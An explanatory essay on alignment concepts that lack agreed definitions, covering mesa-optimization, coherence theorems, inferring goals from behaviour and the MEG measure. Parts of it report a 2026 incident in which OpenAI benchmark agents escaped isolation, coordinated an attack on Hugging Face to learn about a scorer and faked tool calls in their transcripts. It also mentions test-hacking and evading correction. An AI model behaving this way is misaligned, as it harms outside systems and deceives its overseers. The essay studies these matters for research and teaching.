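# Mesa-optimization, natural abstractions and goal-directedness: alignment concepts without agreed mathematical definitions

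## What would it take to turn an alignment concept into mathematics?

AI alignment research tries to get AI systems to pursue what people intend. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) defines the problem as a gap between the objective people care about and the proxy that a training process optimizes. Much of the reasoning about how that gap could become dangerous relies on three concepts. Mesa-optimization occurs when a trained model is itself an optimizer. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour works towards some outcome. Natural abstractions are concepts that many different minds would share. All three are pre-formal, meaning that people use them in arguments, and several candidate definitions may exist, but no mathematical definition is generally accepted.

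The term mesa-optimization comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Training searches for neural network parameters that score well on a criterion written by programmers, called the base objective. Often the resulting network does no searching itself and, for example, just classifies pictures. But it could also be a planner, which compares possible actions and picks those that score well on an objective of its own, the mesa-objective. Programmers don't write the mesa-objective, which is whatever happened to produce good scores in training. For example, suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching a door and trained in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in every training maze. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may competently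 find its way to a red object instead of a door.

Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety* that goal-directedness comes in degrees. A thermostat holds a temperature, a chess engine plans many moves towards checkmate, and a person can choose a goal and revise it over decades. It is hard to say what increases along that scale. Both planning depth and the range of circumstances in which the system still succeeds grow, so a definition has to choose between them or combine them.

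One idea behind natural abstractions, from the alignment researcher John Wentworth, is that most of the world's detail has no predictable effect on anything far away, so minds of limited size may all end up keeping similar summaries. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) illustrates this with a mouse fleeing a cat. The mouse needs the cat's position and direction of movement, but not the motion of each hair, because noise washes out the hairs' effects before they reach the mouse.

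A common argument for AI risk depends on all three concepts. Training selects a model for its score, and the model may turn out to be an optimizer whose objective matches the base objective only on the training data. If the model is also strongly goal-directed, it will keep pursuing that objective when circumstances change, and it may work around people who try to correct it. The objective is framed in the model's own concepts, so people have some hope of finding and reading it inside the network if those concepts match human ones. Otherwise, the objective may have no short English name, unlike the maze agent's mistaken goal.

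The strength of this argument depends on what "optimizer" means. If it means a system that searches internally for high-scoring options, the first step is a claim about a network's internals and could be false. If it means anything whose behaviour scores well on something, the first step is trivially true and nothing alarming follows from it. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) observes that researchers who worry about an AI takeover often use proxy concepts in experiments on current systems, and refer to "goals" where the argument is about optimization. Whether the experiments are relevant to the argument depends on whether the two words refer to the same thing.

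### The motives of the Hugging Face agents

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had given the agents a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to use one specified vulnerability to retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", from a target program. This was impossible for perhaps a third of the targets. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to message one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, an independent evaluator with access to the transcripts, wrote in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" understanding how the automated scorer worked, and less by stealing answer keys.

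The evidence was the agents' written reasoning. An AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in the peak hour and tagged each with its apparent motives. The tags overlap heavily, with 97 agents showing an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 66 in credentials and infrastructure generally. When limited to one primary motive per agent, the model chose the scorer for about 60% of them and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. METR says these two motives were often hard to tell apart and that its staff had no time to inspect the classifications in detail.

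The verdict is probably about right, since many of the agents were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution to steal. On one natural reading, which is counterfactual, the verdict is true if removing any hope of learning about the scorer would have shrunk the attack more than removing the answer keys. METR could not test this on the model behind roughly 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. Levine, writing about the same incident, describes hundreds of agents that took on another agent's goal of hacking the site. Ordinary usage allows both descriptions, so it does not settle whether "the goal" was the means (hacking the site) or the end (learning about the scorer).

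An agent's beliefs also make its goals harder to infer. Within hours the agents had worked out how to compute their flags, and submitting them would have earned full marks. They kept looking for a better trick because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag that came from the wrong method. An observer who knew the real scoring code but not this belief might conclude that the agents did not care about their scores. Other agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task so that the rest could learn from the result. Such an agent might have been pursuing the group's success, doing what a coordinating agent asked, or giving up a score it thought it had already lost. These agents often mention more than one of these motives in their reasoning.

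### From an idea to a checked proof

Turning a concept like "goal" into mathematics takes several steps, and work can stall at any of them. Researchers start with the pre-formal concept and a set of cases that people agree on. They then propose a candidate definition by choosing mathematical objects to represent the system and its surroundings, and stating exactly which of those objects fit the concept. This may lead to a statable theorem, which is a claim whose objects, assumptions and conclusion are precise enough to prove or refute. Someone may then prove it on paper. The last step is a machine-checked proof, written in a formal language such as Lean so that a small trusted program can verify every step.

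Cooperation between programs is a concept that has been fully turned into mathematics, as Levine describes. The informal idea is that two programs able to read each other's source code could cooperate safely in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. One candidate for a safe cooperator, CliqueBot, cooperates exactly when the opponent's code matches its own byte for byte. No opponent can exploit it, but two CliqueBots defect against each other if their code differs even in formatting. A better candidate, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove, in a standard formal theory of arithmetic, that the opponent cooperates with it.

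Barász, Christiano and colleagues proved that two FairBots cooperate, even though each one's decision seems to depend on the other's. The proof uses Löb's theorem: if arithmetic proves "if S is provable, then S", then arithmetic proves S. Let S be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate". If S is provable, each FairBot will eventually find the proof it needs and cooperate, which makes S true. Arithmetic can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves S, and both FairBots cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues have since formalized cooperation of this kind in Lean.

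This theorem is clearly some distance from the original idea. FairBot searches through proofs of unlimited length. A version with a length limit also cooperates once the limit is high enough, but how high it must be is an open problem. Today's AI agents also do not choose their actions by searching for proofs about each other. Lean cannot help with that gap, because a proof checker certifies only that a conclusion follows from the definitions. Levine gives a more ordinary example of the same problem, in which a proving tool returns a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended.

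So most of the difficulty is in the definition, which we can test in five ways. First, it should fit the clear cases. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but Hubinger and colleagues deny that it optimizes for anything, since its human designer did the optimizing. A definition of "optimizer" fails this test if it includes bottle caps or excludes a program that searches for good chess moves.

A good definition also does not depend on arbitrary choices of description. CliqueBot fails this test because its output depends on formatting. Definitions of "natural concept" can fail it too. Chan, Lang and Jenner imagine one observer who tracks a gear's speed of rotation and its temperature, and another who tracks only some weighted sum of the two. If a definition allows every possible weighting, the choice among them depends on the observer's notation rather than on the gear.

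The definition should also tolerate small errors, because trained networks are almost never exactly optimal and measured quantities are almost never exactly independent. And it should be possible to compute whether a real system satisfies it. Levine counts the difficulty of computation as a serious drawback of the classical picture of an agent, which updates its beliefs perfectly and then picks the best plan. With ten possible actions at each of twenty steps, there are already 10²⁰ action sequences to compare.

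Finally, a definition should imply something that its author did not build into it. As a cautionary example, Hubinger and colleagues describe an objective that scores 1 if a system does what it in fact does, and 0 otherwise. Every system, even a brick, maximizes this objective, so we learn nothing about a system from knowing that it does. In *Why Agent Foundations?*, Wentworth (2022) sets a demanding standard, which he calls the acid test. Researchers should show, both mathematically and empirically, that whatever satisfies the definition also has the other properties people expect of the concept.

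These tests can conflict. If the definition requires internal search, it excludes bottle caps, but applying it means finding that search inside a network with billions of parameters.

### The mathematical tools

A policy is a rule, possibly random, that gives an agent's action for each history of observations. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Regret is the gap in expected utility between a policy and the best available policy. Suppose a drone has to deliver a pizza, with utility 1 for success and 0 for failure. The northern route works 90% of the time and the southern route 60%. The best policy is to always fly north, which has an expected utility of 0.9 and a regret of 0. A policy that picks the route by tossing a fair coin has an expected utility of 0.75, so its regret is 0.15.

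Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave the classical reason for describing preferences this way. They showed that an agent ranks lotteries over outcomes as if by the expected value of some utility function u, provided its preferences meet four conditions: it can compare any two lotteries, its preferences never run in a circle, small changes in probability do not make them jump, and mixing the same third lottery into both options in the same proportion does not change which one it prefers. These preferences determine u only up to replacing it with au + b, where a is positive. A figure for regret therefore means little until someone fixes the scale. If a delivery scores 100 instead of 1, the drone's best route stays the same, but the coin-tosser's regret rises from 0.15 to 15.

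The entropy of a variable X, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), is the average uncertainty about X in bits. It is 1 for a fair coin, about 0.47 for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, and 0 for a certain outcome. H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. The mutual information between X and Y is H(Y) − H(Y|X), which is zero exactly when they are independent. Zero correlation is a weaker condition than independence. For example, if X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and Y is X², the correlation is zero, but X determines Y, so the mutual information is the full entropy of Y, about 0.92 bits.

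Two variables can also be dependent but become independent once a third is known. Someone draws a coin from a bag in which half the coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10%, and tosses it twice. The probability of two heads is 0.41, rather than the 0.25 that independent tosses would give, because a first head is evidence that the coin favours heads. For an observer who knows the type of coin, the tosses are independent. In general, X and Y are conditionally independent given Z when P(x, y | z) = P(x | z) P(y | z). The type of coin is a latent variable, which nobody observes directly but which helps explain the observations. Natural latents, a proposed definition of shared concepts, build on conditional independence.

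Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how poorly one probability distribution approximates another. It is KL(r‖s) = Σ r(x) log₂(r(x)/s(x)), the average extra surprise of an observer who expects s when the truth is r. If the observer expects a coin to land heads nine times in ten and the coin is fair, the extra surprise averages 0.74 bits per toss. If the observer expects a fair coin and it lands heads nine times in ten, the average is 0.53 bits. Because the order matters, KL divergence is not a true distance. Training a language model to predict human text reduces a KL divergence. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) also uses prediction. It scores how much better one can predict a policy by assuming a goal than by assuming random action.

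A causal model consists of variables, arrows between them, and a rule for how each variable depends on its direct causes. An intervention replaces the rule that sets one variable and leaves the other rules unchanged. Suppose fire breaks out on 1% of days and always makes smoke, while smoke also appears on 4% of days without fire. Seeing smoke raises the probability of fire to about 20%, but making smoke with a machine leaves it at 1%.

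To put an agent into such a model, one marks some variables as decisions, which the agent's policy sets, and others as utilities, which score the result. A thermostat has a single decision, whether to call for heat. If its utility is 1 when the room is near 20 degrees and 0 otherwise, its regret in an ordinary house is close to zero. But if an intervention wires its output to an air conditioner, calling for heat when the room is cold makes the room colder. Levine contrasts the thermostat with an agent that keeps succeeding after such rewirings, which would need a model of what causes what.

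### Does safety work need the definitions?

Wentworth thinks it does, and his argument starts from Goodhart's law, the principle that a proxy stops being a good one once people optimize for it. He tells the story of a Soviet nail factory whose planners rewarded the number of nails and got tiny, useless ones. They switched to rewarding total weight and got lumps of steel. AI training can go wrong this way at two points. Human ratings are a proxy for what humans want, and the goal a system learns may be only a proxy for the ratings. Both can look fine until a powerful system optimizes hard for them. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) points to recent mathematical results in which a discrepancy that does little harm in many situations leads to significant failures under strong optimization.

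Wentworth disagrees with the common conclusion that every formal target is a flawed proxy that will eventually fail. His counterexample is about information leaks. Suppose engineers design a device so that its stray radio signal has zero correlation with the secrets inside. An adversary with better statistics may still extract the secrets, just as X above reveals Y despite zero correlation. If the engineers had ensured zero mutual information instead, no adversary could learn anything about the secrets from the signal. Wentworth calls a formulation this robust a "true name". With true names for "optimizer" and "goal", he argues, people could inspect a trained system directly for an inner optimizer with the wrong goal. But zero correlation is also a precise mathematical condition, and it can fail to protect the secrets, which is a reason to put any proposed definition through the tests above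 before trusting it.

Wentworth concedes that people sometimes succeed without a true name. One-time pads, a method of encryption, were obviously secure long before anyone could prove it, and competitive markets produced good nails without a theory of markets. But people also repeatedly got encryption and markets badly wrong, and it was rarely obvious beforehand which parts of a design mattered.

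It is also unclear whether concepts like agency have true names at all. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, finds encouragement in the history of computation. Turing's definition did not come from experiments, and people invented fully general programming languages before they built fully general computers. A critical commenter on the essay replies that computation may be an exception, an intuitive idea that happened to formalize well, and that only experiments can show whether a definition applies to anything real. Another commenter answers with a list of concepts that were first developed without experiments, including information theory. The list is impressive, but the critic is right that observation then had to sort the good ideas from the bad. Altair sees no use for experiments on existing models, arguing that these models do not display the phenomenon in question, but that position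 has been harder to defend since the Hugging Face attack.

The opposing view is that safety researchers can measure bad behaviour, train it away and measure again, with informal concepts as a guide. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), the alignment researcher Jan Leike argues that the problem increasingly looks solvable. The warning signs in that essay are behaviours such as hacking test cases, deceiving in evaluations and lying, and researchers can count hacked tests without defining "goal". *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that models have become more aligned on multiple measures as they have become more capable, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. Even agency has a stopgap measure in the time horizon, which Levine describes as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system still completes about half the time.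 On software tasks it had reached about sixteen hours by May 2026.

Capabilities research is a precedent for this view, since it has advanced far without an agreed definition of intelligence. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accepts the precedent but doubts that it applies to alignment. Alignment also concerns what a system must never do, and good benchmark scores are weak evidence that a system will never do it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds that a system with the wrong goal may behave well because good behaviour serves that goal, so good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of alignment as systems become more capable. In February 2026 the same paper described the evidence for deliberate scheming as limited and often anecdotal.

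The July transcripts are more concrete, although they show little effort to fool people. At least 96 of about 1,300 contain faked tool calls, in which the recorded command is not the one that ran. The agents were trying out ways to fool an automated scorer they imagined. METR caught these fakes without a theory of goals, which supports the behavioural side, but it could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

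How much the definitions matter therefore depends on which failures researchers expect. Counting failures is enough for lies and test-hacking that show up in tests. It is not enough for the maze agent that pursues red things, because that agent never fails in the training mazes. Another test would expose it only if somebody thought to change the colour of the doors. If researchers had a sound definition of "goal" that they could apply to the network itself, they would not have to guess what to change. An unsound definition would give them another proxy.

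## Can a system's goals be read off its behaviour?

The obvious way to look for a system's goals without understanding its internals is to watch what it chooses. Economists do this with people and call it revealed preference. They assume that people choose rationally and infer what they want from their choices.

### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives

Stated exactly, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is about a finite set of outcomes and the lotteries over them, each of which gives every outcome a probability. L ≽ M means that the agent likes lottery L at least as much as M, and L ≻ M means that it strictly prefers L. The four conditions on the agent's preferences, called axioms, are:

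- Completeness: for any L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Independence: if L ≻ M, then pL + (1−p)N ≻ pM + (1−p)N for every N and every p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if L ≻ M ≻ N, then there are p and q strictly between 0 and 1 such that pL + (1−p)N ≻ M ≻ qL + (1−q)N.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four exactly when there is a utility function u such that L ≽ M if and only if Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω), where the sums run over the outcomes ω.

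To construct u, we assign utility 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. For any outcome in between, there is some gamble between the best and worst that the agent likes exactly as much, and the outcome's utility is the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. If a drone's owner likes a late delivery exactly as much as a 70% chance of an on-time delivery and a 30% chance of a crash, late delivery has utility 0.7. Independence lets us replace late delivery with that gamble in any lottery, so the owner likes an even chance of on-time or late delivery exactly as much as an 85% chance of on-time delivery and a 15% chance of a crash. That 85% chance is the lottery's expected utility, 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85.

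The theorem represents a complete ranking of infinitely many lotteries with one number per outcome. It does not show where the ranking came from or whether a given system has one. *Utility Engineering* (2025) applies this framework to language models, computing utilities from the preferences the models express. If a utility function fits the models' answers well, that is a finding about the answers, because they could have been inconsistent. But a system can rank outcomes consistently when asked and still do nothing to bring about the ones it ranks highest.

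### Any behaviour maximizes something

Every system perfectly maximizes some utility function. One such function assigns 1 to the complete history of what the system observed and did, and 0 to every other history. The brick that maximizes an objective of doing whatever it does is one case of this construction.

A similar trick works for a whole deterministic policy. We give the system one point for every step at which it follows the policy, and no further points after its first departure. Without that cutoff, the policy might not maximize the score. Suppose a robot's policy is to twitch, and twitching breaks it at the first step. Twitching then earns one point, while holding still once and then twitching for nine steps might earn nine.

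The same preferences can violate the theorem's axioms under one description of the outcomes and satisfy them under another. Consider an agent that will pay a penny to swap tea for coffee, another to swap coffee for juice, and another to swap juice for tea. It ends up with the tea it started with and three cents less. If the outcomes are drinks and money, no utility function fits these preferences. But if the outcomes are whole histories, the agent may just like histories with a lot of swapping, and a utility function can represent that. Whether its behaviour is incoherent depends on which outcomes the observer counts as the same, and the observer can't work that out from the behaviour alone.

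The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used the triviality objection against a common argument for AI risk. According to that argument, people will not be able to spot exploitable mistakes in a system much smarter than they are, so it will look to them like an expected utility maximizer, and such maximizers tend to acquire resources and resist shutdown. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarizes Shah's reply in two premises, that any behaviour maximizes some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. Maximizing a utility function therefore does not make a system goal-directed. A robot that twitches forever maximizes some utility function, and nobody can exploit it, but it won't take over anything. Shah agrees that nobody would build a superintelligent twitching robot, but that is a fact about what people build and does not follow from any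 theorem about preferences.

The comment accepts this argument as technically sound but says it misses a connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes the connection as a pressure. An agent with conflicting preferences about outcomes does worse by its own standards than a consistent one would, so it has a reason to become consistent. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also grants that coherence is compatible with any behaviour, but adds that more coherent systems may look more goal-directed in the ordinary sense. This seems right for the drink-swapper, if all it wants is drinks and money. This reasoning does not apply to the twitching robot, because it has no conflicting aims to reconcile.

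A stronger reply is that reinforcement learning usually scores what an agent achieves, so an agent that goes round in circles gets low scores even if its behaviour maximises some utility function over histories. Levine adds that competition may select against agents that others can exploit. These are good reasons to expect trained agents to steer towards outcomes, but they depend mostly on the training process. They also don't tell us which outcomes an agent will steer towards, as the maze agent that learned to pursue red things illustrates.

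### Must a capable agent have complete preferences?

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (writing as EJT) disputes an earlier step. Many authors claim that certain theorems prove that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies if it cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in at least one way the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley checked the theorems they cite and found that none proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do show that some agents will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain only the agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem is about dominated policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

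Thornley rejects the completeness axiom. Suppose someone has to choose between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album and prefers neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If they still prefer neither, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and their preferences are incomplete.

The standard argument against such gaps is a money pump. Let A be the egg, A− the egg minus a dollar, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A−, but has a gap between B and each of them. It first chooses between keeping A and moving on to a choice between B and A−. Its preferences allow it to move on and then take A−, even though it could have had A, but they don't require this. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option strictly worse than one it has already turned down, so if it gives up A, it will take B. This rule protects the agent from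 every money pump for completeness, and never makes it act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from them.

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum's page for *there are no coherence theorems* calls the title plainly wrong and says that Thornley needs a more compelling case against completeness. The dispute over the title is partly about terminology, since many people use "coherence theorem" for any result that derives a utility function from plausible axioms. The argument about completeness is better than the title, and completeness has long had prominent doubters. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann calling it perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory. The same paper shows that, under other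 conditions, a family of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences. In such representations, an agent typically prefers one option to another only when every function in the family ranks it higher.

Incomplete preferences are also easy to miss. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that the preference data used to align AI systems generally comes from people who had to pick one of two options and could not say that they were incomparable. A single forced choice looks the same whether it reflects preference, indifference or incomparability. An observer could test for incomparability by adding small bonuses to one option, but would still have to assume that the system values the bonus.

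### One policy, many goals

Even if a system has a single reward function, we might be unable to find it, because the system's behaviour depends both on its reward function and on how well it pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a version of this for an AI that watches a person and tries to infer their preferences. They represent the person's rationality, including every bias, by a planner, a function that turns any reward function into a policy. A planner p and a reward function R fit the person if p(R) is the person's actual policy.

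Consider a courier who rides when the road is clear and waits when it is flooded. At least three pairs fit.

| Planner | Reward on a clear road | Reward on a flooded road | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | ride 1, wait 0 | ride −1, wait 0 | takes the higher reward |
| Anti-rational | ride −1, wait 0 | ride 1, wait 0 | takes the lower reward |
| Fixed rule | always 0 | always 0 | rides if clear, waits if flooded |

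In the first row, the courier wants to deliver parcels and avoid drowning. In the second, the courier wants to ride into floods and gets every decision wrong. In the third, the courier wants nothing. All three descriptions predict the same action in every situation, so observing the courier further cannot show which is correct. Any reward function fits any policy if we pair it with a planner that ignores the reward and outputs that policy.

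An assistant that mistakenly accepted the second row would try to get the courier into the flood. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, without assumptions about the planner, whatever an assistant does, its regret is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function it cannot rule out.

Preferring the simplest hypothesis, the usual remedy when too many fit, cannot rule out degenerate answers such as the fixed-rule pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. In the simplest pair that fits the courier, running the planner on the reward function gives the courier's policy, and a few more lines of code turn that policy into the fixed-rule pair. The shortest program for the fixed-rule pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the one for the simplest pair. The same holds for a rational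 planner whose reward is 1 for doing whatever the courier does, which is the triviality objection again.

It also cannot reliably tell a goal from its opposite. Putting a minus sign in front of both planner and reward takes very little code, so the planner-reward pairs containing R and −R are similar in length. Even a small difference could matter, because if each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, ten bits would favour the shorter pair by about a thousand to one. But which pair is shorter may depend on details of the programming language, which shouldn't decide whether we conclude that someone wants to drown.

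These results assume a reasonable programming language, in which the conversions are short. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that one could invent a language in which the true pair is written as a single character. They also argue, without proving it, that the pair people would consider correct is much more complex than the degenerate ones. It has to contain exact facts about human bias, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

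People do infer each other's goals, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation, for instance about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. An AI would need some of these assumptions built in. The same behaviour also fits many combinations of goals and beliefs about the world, as it did for the Hugging Face agents. When the goal is known, behaviour can sometimes reveal the beliefs.

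### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett answers in terms of how an observer predicts the system. From the physical stance, we predict a system from its construction and the laws of physics. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and predict that it will do what its beliefs and desires recommend. On this view, calling a system an agent means that we can predict it well from the intentional stance.

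Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, illustrate this with three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, which a desire to reach the ground would not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description, "heat when it is too cold", is about as simple as the goal, "keep the room near the set temperature". For the third example, a game-playing computer, they use the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The network can play well by reacting to the board without searching ahead, but a mechanical description of it is an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

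This also answers the triviality objection. A utility function that assigns 1 to a single exact history has to specify that history, so it is no shorter than a list of everything the system did, and we could not have written it down before the system acted.

Orseau and colleagues calculate the probability that a system is an agent rather than a device. A device hypothesis maps what the system has observed and done so far directly to probabilities for its next action. An agent hypothesis specifies a utility function and assigns probability 1 − ε to the system taking a best action and ε to it taking some other action. D is the probability of the observed actions averaged over all the device hypotheses, weighted by their prior probabilities, and G is the same average over the agent hypotheses. If agents and devices start out equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent is G/(G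 + D) by Bayes's rule.

The error rate ε is unknown, so the calculation averages over every value from 0 to 1. Suppose a system takes the single best of four actions for some goal ten times in a row. The probability of this is 1/11 if the system has that goal, compared with about one in a million if it acts at random. A system that makes mistakes can still count as an agent, because mistakes only make higher values of ε more likely.

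The experiments use a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. There are four possible goals, one per balloon. A device reacts only to its last move and to what is directly in front of it, which still allows about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each kind of hypothesis assigned to the triangle's path, so a lower value means a better fit.

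| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles, 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
| Turning at each wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent |
| Random, 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | device (92%) |

The gap of 6.85 for the magenta balloon means that path was about 940 times more probable under the agent hypotheses. The detour to the blue balloon takes almost twice as many steps as necessary, but it is even stronger evidence for an agent because simple reactions would rarely reach the balloon.

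The verdicts depend heavily on which hypotheses are compared. On another path, the triangle heads for one balloon and then turns towards another. Devices score 64.49 on it and agents with one fixed goal score 92.14, so the triangle looks like a device. If agents may change goals along the way, they score 30.30, and the triangle looks like an agent. The wall-follower might also look more like an agent if "avoid walls" were one of the possible goals. For the random path, giving each move a probability of one quarter would score 138.6, which is better than either devices or agents, so the 92% means only that devices explained the path less badly than agents did.

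One way to try to avoid hand-picked hypotheses is to include every computable device and give shorter programs more weight, but this limits the odds in favour of "agent", however much evidence there is. A short general-purpose planning program with a goal attached is itself a device, so the device description of an agent is longer than the agent description by at most the length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues consider a different prior that also penalizes computing time. This causes the opposite problem, because the penalty doesn't count the time agent hypotheses spend planning, and everything may start to look like an agent. They suggest doubling the length penalty on utility functions to fix this, which is itself a choice made by hand.

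Orseau and colleagues present this dependence on the observer as part of the definition, but it is awkward for safety work because two auditors with different priors could watch the same system and disagree about whether it has goals. The method also assumes a boundary between the system and its surroundings, and a different boundary could change the answer. MEG replaces the device hypotheses with random action.

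The method avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's result only by assuming that agents are roughly rational. Suppose we add, for each balloon, an anti-rational agent whose goal is to avoid it, with the same prior weight as the rational agent whose goal is to reach it. Both agents would make the same moves, so G does not change, and the method still classifies the triangle heading for the magenta balloon as an agent. But the probability previously assigned to the goal of reaching each balloon is now split evenly between reaching it and avoiding it. An observer could then be almost certain that the triangle has a goal, but have no evidence about whether that goal is to reach the balloon or avoid it.

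## How can goal-directedness be given a number?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which compares predictions made by assuming a system pursues a goal with predictions made by assuming it acts uniformly at random. MEG therefore needs no hypotheses about devices.

### How to calculate MEG

Suppose a robot faces two buttons. They light up one at a time, equally often, and pressing the lit button earns a point. The robot presses the lit button 90% of the time. To calculate its MEG, we first choose a decision variable and a utility function. Here, the decision variable is the button the robot presses, and the utility is 1 for a point and 0 for no point.

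We then form a family of model policies for this goal. For each achievable expected utility, the family contains the most random policy that achieves it, as measured by entropy. The robot's expected utility is 0.9. A policy could achieve that by always being correct when the left button is lit and being correct 80% of the time when the right button is lit, but its choices would have an average entropy of only 0.36 bits. The family instead contains the policy that is correct 90% of the time for both buttons, because its entropy of 0.47 bits is the highest possible at that expected utility. Choosing the most random policy means assuming nothing about the robot except how well it does.

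Next, we find the member of the family that best predicts the robot's choices. Each member's score is the average logarithm of the probability it assigns to what the robot did. A member that presses the lit button with probability q scores 0.9 log₂ q + 0.1 log₂(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0.9, where it is −0.47 bits. Finally, we subtract the score of uniform random action, log₂(1/2) = −1 bit. The robot's MEG is therefore 0.53 bits, or 1 − H(0.9), where H(0.9) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. MEG is 1 bit for a robot that always presses the lit button and 0 for one that presses at random.

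For a policy π and a utility function U, with any number of decisions, the formula is

MEG(π, U) = max E[ Σ ( log₂ m(d | o) − log₂(1/n) ) ]

The maximum is over the policies m in the family, and the sum is over the decisions. Each decision d is one of n available actions, o is the information the system has when it decides, and E is the average over what happens when the system follows π.

Being predictable does not by itself raise a policy's MEG. A robot that always presses the left button is perfectly predictable, but it earns a point only half the time. The most random policy with that expected utility chooses between the buttons uniformly at random, so the robot's MEG for earning points is 0.

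The score measures the evidence for the best model over random action. Ten presses by the 90% robot are worth 5.3 bits, and a run of nine hits and one miss is about 40 times more probable under the best model than under random action. Short runs overstate the score, however. MacDermott and colleagues say that averaging over recorded runs gives an unbiased estimate, but this is true only if the model is chosen in advance. If we watch a random robot press one button once, some model in the family predicts that press with certainty, and the robot scores a full bit.

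A robot that always presses the unlit button also scores 1, because the family includes the policy with an expected utility of 0. MacDermott and colleagues defend this because MEG measures how unlikely it is that a system's performance is an accident, and always pressing the unlit button is unlikely to be one. They also describe a variant that gives a negative score to any policy that does worse than random, so the robot scores −1 for the goal of seeking the light and +1 for the goal of avoiding it. Most people would probably prefer this, but it assumes that the robot does not choose the actions that are worst for its goal, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot justify that assumption.

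### What the theorems guarantee

MEG stays the same if we replace U with aU + b, for any nonzero a. A definition needs this property for positive a, because preferences determine a utility function only up to such a change. For a single decision, each policy in the family gives an action a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β is 0 for random choice, rises with skill, and is negative for policies that do worse than random. MEG uses the best-fitting β, which is about 2.2 for the 90% robot if a hit is worth one point and 1.1 if it is worth two, so the predictions are the same in both cases. If we fixed β at 1, doubling every utility would change the predictions and therefore the score. MEG also stays the same when a is negative, which turns a goal into its opposite, so the robot that avoids the light scores as high as the one that seeks it.

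MEG ranges from 0 to at most the sum of log₂ n over all decisions, where n is the number of actions available at each one. A policy that acts uniformly at random scores 0, and a policy reaches the maximum if it is the only best policy or the only worst one. If two of three buttons earn a point, a robot that always earns the point scores 0.58 bits rather than the maximum of 1.58, because it could more easily have succeeded by luck than if only one button earned a point. The maximum also grows with the number of decisions, which makes raw scores from tasks of different sizes hard to compare. For example, a score of five bits is impossible for a single choice between two buttons but very low for a thousand such choices.

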